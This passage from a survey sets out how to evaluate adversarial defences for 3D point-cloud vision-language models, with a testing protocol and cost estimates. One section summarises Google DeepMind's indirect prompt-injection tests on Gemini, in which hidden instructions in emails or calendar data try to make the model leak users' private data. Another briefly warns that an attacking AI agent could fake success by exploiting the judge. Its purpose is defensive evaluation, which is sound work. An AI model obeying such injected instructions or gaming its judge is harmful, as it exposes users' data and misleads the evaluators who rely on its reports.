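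Models may answer spatial questions too unreliably for an attack to lower their scores much. Ma and colleagues asked questions from four viewing directions and adjusted the correct answer each time. GPT4Scene, the best model they tested, answered only 0.5% of questions correctly from all four. It also works mainly from images, so changing the point cloud may hardly affect it. An evaluator would have to alter the video frames to test its security, and the result would be weak evidence about models that read point clouds.

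## How much attacking is enough, and what should the report contain?

No number of failed attacks proves that a defended model is secure, because the next attack may succeed. Failed attacks can still be convincing evidence of security if the attackers understood the defence, changed their methods when an attack failed, and continued until more effort made almost no difference. One successful attack and a clean baseline are enough to show that a defence is weak.

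Running a standard list of attacks isn't a convincing search, because for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still weak. Tramèr and colleagues call this an informal "no-free-lunch theorem". SOR is close to an example, since in one comparison it stopped basic C&W almost completely but barely affected HiT-ADV.

### What the developers of thirteen defences missed

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, all published at leading machine-learning conferences, without needing new techniques. Most of the defences' developers had already tried adaptive attacks. One lesson, from seven of the defences, was to attack the whole defence, including any preprocessing. Another, from five, was to choose a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success. A third, also from five, was to optimise the loss with a different method or better settings.

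Some of the original tests contained bugs. The PGD attack used to test one detector left out the sign function, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient. The attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard loss and 32% with another, although the two usually perform about equally well. This gap led Tramèr and colleagues to inspect the code. They then built an attack that reduced accuracy to 0% without triggering the detector.

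Another defence failed even though its developers seemed to have tested it properly. It paired an ordinary image classifier with one detector per class. If the classifier predicted "truck", the truck detector checked the image and could reject it. The developers' attack first made the classifier predict a wrong class, then raised the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors. If the classifier predicted "truck" but the ship detector had the highest score, the attack spent its perturbation budget on a detector that the system would not use.

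For each wrong class, Tramèr and colleagues pushed the classifier towards that class and then raised the score of its detector. They kept the best result across all wrong classes. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, with thresholds that rejected 5% of clean images. For a second version of the defence, which used only the detectors, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

They said they stopped there because the defence was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, and because their attack was simple enough to check. Increasing the steps from 100 to 200 and using ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

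It also helps to find out which part of a defence makes it robust. After Tramèr and colleagues reduced ME-Net's accuracy to 15%, they removed its image-cleaning step, attacked the classifier alone, and couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Most of the remaining robustness therefore came from training on damaged images rather than from the cleaning step.

### Static and adaptive tests of Gemini

The same problem affects models that millions of people use. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models against instructions hidden in retrieved data, such as an email. The attacker tried to make the model pass on a user's private information.

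Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks of this kind. In a set of 1,799 prompts, attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers then optimised attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. The best attack succeeded in 94.6% of test conversations when it exploited a calendar function and in 53.6% when it exploited an email function. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function.

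Adapting the attack explains only part of the difference between 18% and 94.6%. The lower figure covers many old attacks and several tools, while the higher one comes from the best new attack in one scenario. The tests also left out the extra safeguards that surround Gemini in Google's products. Even so, Shi, Lin and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped after the static test.

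Relying on a single adaptive method would also have been misleading, because one of the three succeeded only 4.2% of the time with email and never with the calendar. Against eight add-on defences for Gemini 2.0, adaptive attacks did worse than static ones in eight of 24 comparisons and matched or beat them in the other 16. The researchers suspect that some defences gave the optimisation a misleading signal.

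### Who should do the attacking?

Developers should attack first because they know the system best. But they have a reason to stop when the results look good, and they tend to test the weaknesses they had in mind when they designed the defence. An independent team avoids these problems if it gets the code, the weights and the freedom to change the attack. Tramèr and colleagues had code for all thirteen defences, and the developers of twelve confirmed that the new attacks worked.

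AI agents could reduce the work needed for independent testing. An agent that reads a defence's code, writes an attack and revises it after a failure follows much the same process as a human team. Shi, Lin and colleagues already use language models to write and revise attacks, because manual testing couldn't keep up with the development of Gemini. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could evaluate defences comprehensively, partly because AutoAttack only partly broke two defences that they had broken completely. But AutoAttack is a fixed collection of attacks, so their argument doesn't rule out agents that revise their attacks.

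An evaluator can first test the agent on a defence with a known weakness, such as DUP-Net. If the agent can't bring DUP-Net's accuracy close to zero, its failure against a new defence is only weak evidence that the new defence is robust. A separate program should check that every altered point cloud stays within the perturbation budget and then rerun the model on it, because an agent might otherwise appear to succeed by breaking the rules or exploiting the judge.

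### When to stop

The evaluator should choose the stopping rule before seeing any results. For a test on 200 objects, it could be:

- Double the number of steps, and then the number of random starts, until a doubling lowers robust accuracy by less than one percentage point.
- Switch to a different kind of attack, such as a new loss or a gradient-free search.
- Stop when two new kinds of attack in a row have each broken no more than two additional objects.

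The second and third parts are necessary because an attack can level off too early, as PGD did against the group of disagreeing networks.

If a new attack fails on all of 100 surviving objects, its success rate on similar objects is probably below about 3%. This bound doesn't cover attacks that nobody has tried. The report should therefore plot robust accuracy against effort and list the attacks that failed, so that the next team can build on them. If the money runs out before testing is finished, the evaluator can still report that no attack succeeded within, say, 1,000 hours of computing, though this is a weaker claim than robustness.

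### What a certificate offers

A certificate replaces the search for attacks with a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models*, by Gu, Lu and colleagues, mentions one such method, PointGuard (2021), which classifies many random subsets of a point cloud and takes a majority vote.

A simple version of the guarantee follows from counting. Suppose a cloud has $n$ points, each subset contains $k$ of them, and the attacker changes $r$ points. A subset without any changed points gives the same answer as before, so the attacker can influence at most this share of the votes:

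$$q = 1-\frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Let $p_A$ be the original vote share of the leading answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. At worst, the attacker takes $q$ from the first and adds $q$ to the second. The result therefore can't change as long as

$$p_A-p_B > 2q$$

For a cloud of 8,192 points and subsets of 64, a vote of 90% to 5% guarantees the answer against changes to any 70 points, however far they move. Those 70 points are less than 1% of the cloud, whereas Inflate3D can move all the points in half of the patches. Larger subsets weaken the guarantee. If each subset contained half the cloud, a single changed point would appear in half of them, and even a unanimous vote would guarantee nothing.

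The model would also have to recognise a mug from 64 points, which would probably mean retraining it and losing details such as a small handle. Free-text answers need sorting into categories before they can be counted as votes. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the vote shares are estimates. With 1,000 subsets, a share of 90% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. At the 0.65 seconds per answer that Sun and colleagues measured for PointLLM on ModelNet40, 1,000 answers for one object would take about 11 minutes. These certificates are suited to defending against an attacker who can change only a few points. For the published attacks on 3D VLMs, evaluators still have to search for inputs that fool the model.

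### A protocol in ten steps

1. Write down the claim before testing. An example is "PointLLM behind SOR names the right category for at least 60% of ModelNet40 objects when no coordinate moves by more than 0.02".
2. Fix the threat model. This includes the attacker's goal, knowledge of the defence and prompt, and limits on position, colour and the number of points.
3. Measure the clean baseline. Run unaltered objects with and without the defence, and repeat with random noise of the permitted size.
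4. Run a static attack as a sanity check. It should break the undefended model. If it doesn't, repair it before continuing.
5. Attack each component, then the whole system. For SOR followed by SRS, this means SOR alone, SRS alone and both together. Include the static attack's result among the starting points.
6. Run a gradient-free attack on some of the same objects. If it breaks objects that survived the gradient attack, look for gradient masking.
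7. Remove the budget. The attack should now succeed almost every time, and for a targeted attack it should do at least as well as a copy of the target object.
8. Take the worst case for each object across all attacks. Use new random draws for the final score, and have people check the answers that the judge marked wrong.
9. Give a confidence interval for every main result, along with the number of objects and the judge's measured error rates.
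10. Release the code, settings, random seeds, attacked point clouds and model answers. With these, another team can rescore the results without repeating the attack, or start from the attacked clouds and try to improve on them.

### What the protocol would cost

Neither study of 3D VLMs gives the time per attack step, so an estimate has to start from the model's size. A language model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations per token for a forward pass. A prompt with 513 point tokens and a short caption has roughly 600 tokens, so a forward pass takes about 8.4 trillion operations. Computing the gradient for the input roughly doubles the total to 16.8 trillion. At a realistic 40 trillion operations per second, each gradient takes about 0.42 seconds.

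The table rounds this up to 0.5 seconds for a gradient through the whole model. It also uses assumed times of 0.25 seconds for a forward pass and 0.05 seconds for a gradient through the encoder and projector alone. A generated answer takes 0.84 seconds, the time Sun and colleagues measured on Objaverse. The main attacks cover 200 objects, two budgets, two losses and two starts. Each attack runs for 200 steps, with a check of the model's answer every 20 steps. Defences that include SRS use 20 random draws per step, 10 per check and 50 for the final score.

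| Test | Hours on one GPU |
|---|---|
| Static attack on the undefended model | 28 |
| Adaptive attack on SOR | 28 |
| Adaptive attack on SRS | 533 |
| Adaptive attack on SOR followed by SRS | 533 |
| Gradient-free attack, 50 objects, 20,000 forward passes each | 69 |
| Unlimited attack, 50 objects, 1,000 steps each | 7 |
| Total | about 1,200 |

Eight GPUs would finish in a little over six days. At an assumed price of $1 per GPU-hour, the test would cost about $1,200, which is probably less than the cost of the attackers' working time. Testing SOR alone would take about 130 GPU-hours. The time for a full gradient is the most uncertain estimate, and doubling that time would add about 940 GPU-hours.

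The evaluator can save most of this time by running the faster visual-token attack first and using the caption attack only on objects that the first attack fails to fool. If the first attack fools 85% of objects, about what Liu and Cheung achieved on ModelNet40, the total falls to roughly 400 hours.

### Five published evaluations

MRPD, a defence that Gu and colleagues presented at AAAI 2026, shows why the protocol requires the worst case. It adds a few trainable vectors, called prompts, to the networks that a point-cloud classifier uses to process the object and the class names. During training, it brings the classifier's features closer to those of three "teachers": an image model that receives depth images of the object, a text encoder and a stronger 3D model. The classifier doesn't need the teachers after training, so the defence adds no delay.

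On ModelNet40, the defended classifier averaged 72.58% accuracy over eight white-box attacks, compared with 65.89% for adversarial training. But an attacker would choose AdvPC, which reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 39.99%.

Attacks transferred from another model did even more damage, reducing accuracy to 65.72% on average and to 26.42% with AdvPC. Without a defence, white-box attacks did more damage, as is usual, with accuracy at 21.10% compared with 46.90% under transferred attacks. The reversal suggests that the white-box attacks on MRPD were too weak, or that Gu and colleagues computed them on a classifier without the prompts. PGD was weak even against the undefended classifier, lowering its accuracy only from 70.99% to 63.82%.

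If each defence is judged by the most damaging attack in either test, MRPD scores 26.42% on ModelNet40, slightly worse than adversarial training's 29.34%. It still leads on the real scans of ScanObjectNN, with 44.07% against 40.18%.

The next table applies the protocol to MRPD and four evaluations from earlier sections. For Inflate3D, PWAVEP and MRPD, it covers the main text of each paper.

| Step | Liu and Cheung | Inflate3D | PointDP | PWAVEP | MRPD |
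|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Wrong answers are easy to cause, chosen ones hard | Attacks lengthen answers, even after filtering | Purifier withstands adaptive attacks | Filter restores accuracy | Prompts withstand many kinds of attack |
| Attacker's knowledge | Model, not filters | Model; filters not mentioned | Model and purifier in adaptive tests | Model and data; filter not mentioned | "Full model access"; prompts not mentioned |
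| Fixed budget | No, search for each object | Yes, 0.1 | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Clean objects through the defence | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Static attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, transferred from another model |
| Adaptive attack | No | None described | Yes, probably with incomplete gradients | None described | Unclear |
| Gradient-free attack | No | No | Yes, two | No | No |
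| Unlimited attack | Yes, but it mostly failed | No | No | No | No |
| Worst case per object | No | No, average lengths | No | No | No, average over attacks |
| Uncertainty | No intervals | No intervals, 100 objects per dataset | No intervals, 128 objects in adaptive tests | Average of five runs, no intervals | No intervals |
| Release | Code | None mentioned | Unclear | Code and data | Code |

The missing tests matter least for the first two studies' main attack results, because a successful attack on an undefended model doesn't depend on them. They matter more for Liu and Cheung's claim that targeted attacks are hard, and most for the three defences. PointDP's evaluation includes more of the necessary tests than the others, but its strongest attacks may have used the wrong gradient.

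Several of the missing tests would take little effort. Measuring the clean baseline missing from both studies of 3D VLMs would take a few hours. For MRPD, an evaluator could start the white-box attack from the transferred point clouds, which already do more damage.

PWAVEP may also be easy to attack with gradients. Li and colleagues use the model's gradients to choose which points to smooth or delete, and this choice is hard to differentiate. But once the choice and the neighbour lists are fixed, each cleaned coordinate is a weighted sum of the input coordinates. An attacker can therefore treat those choices as a fixed mask, as the attack on DUP-Net did with SOR.
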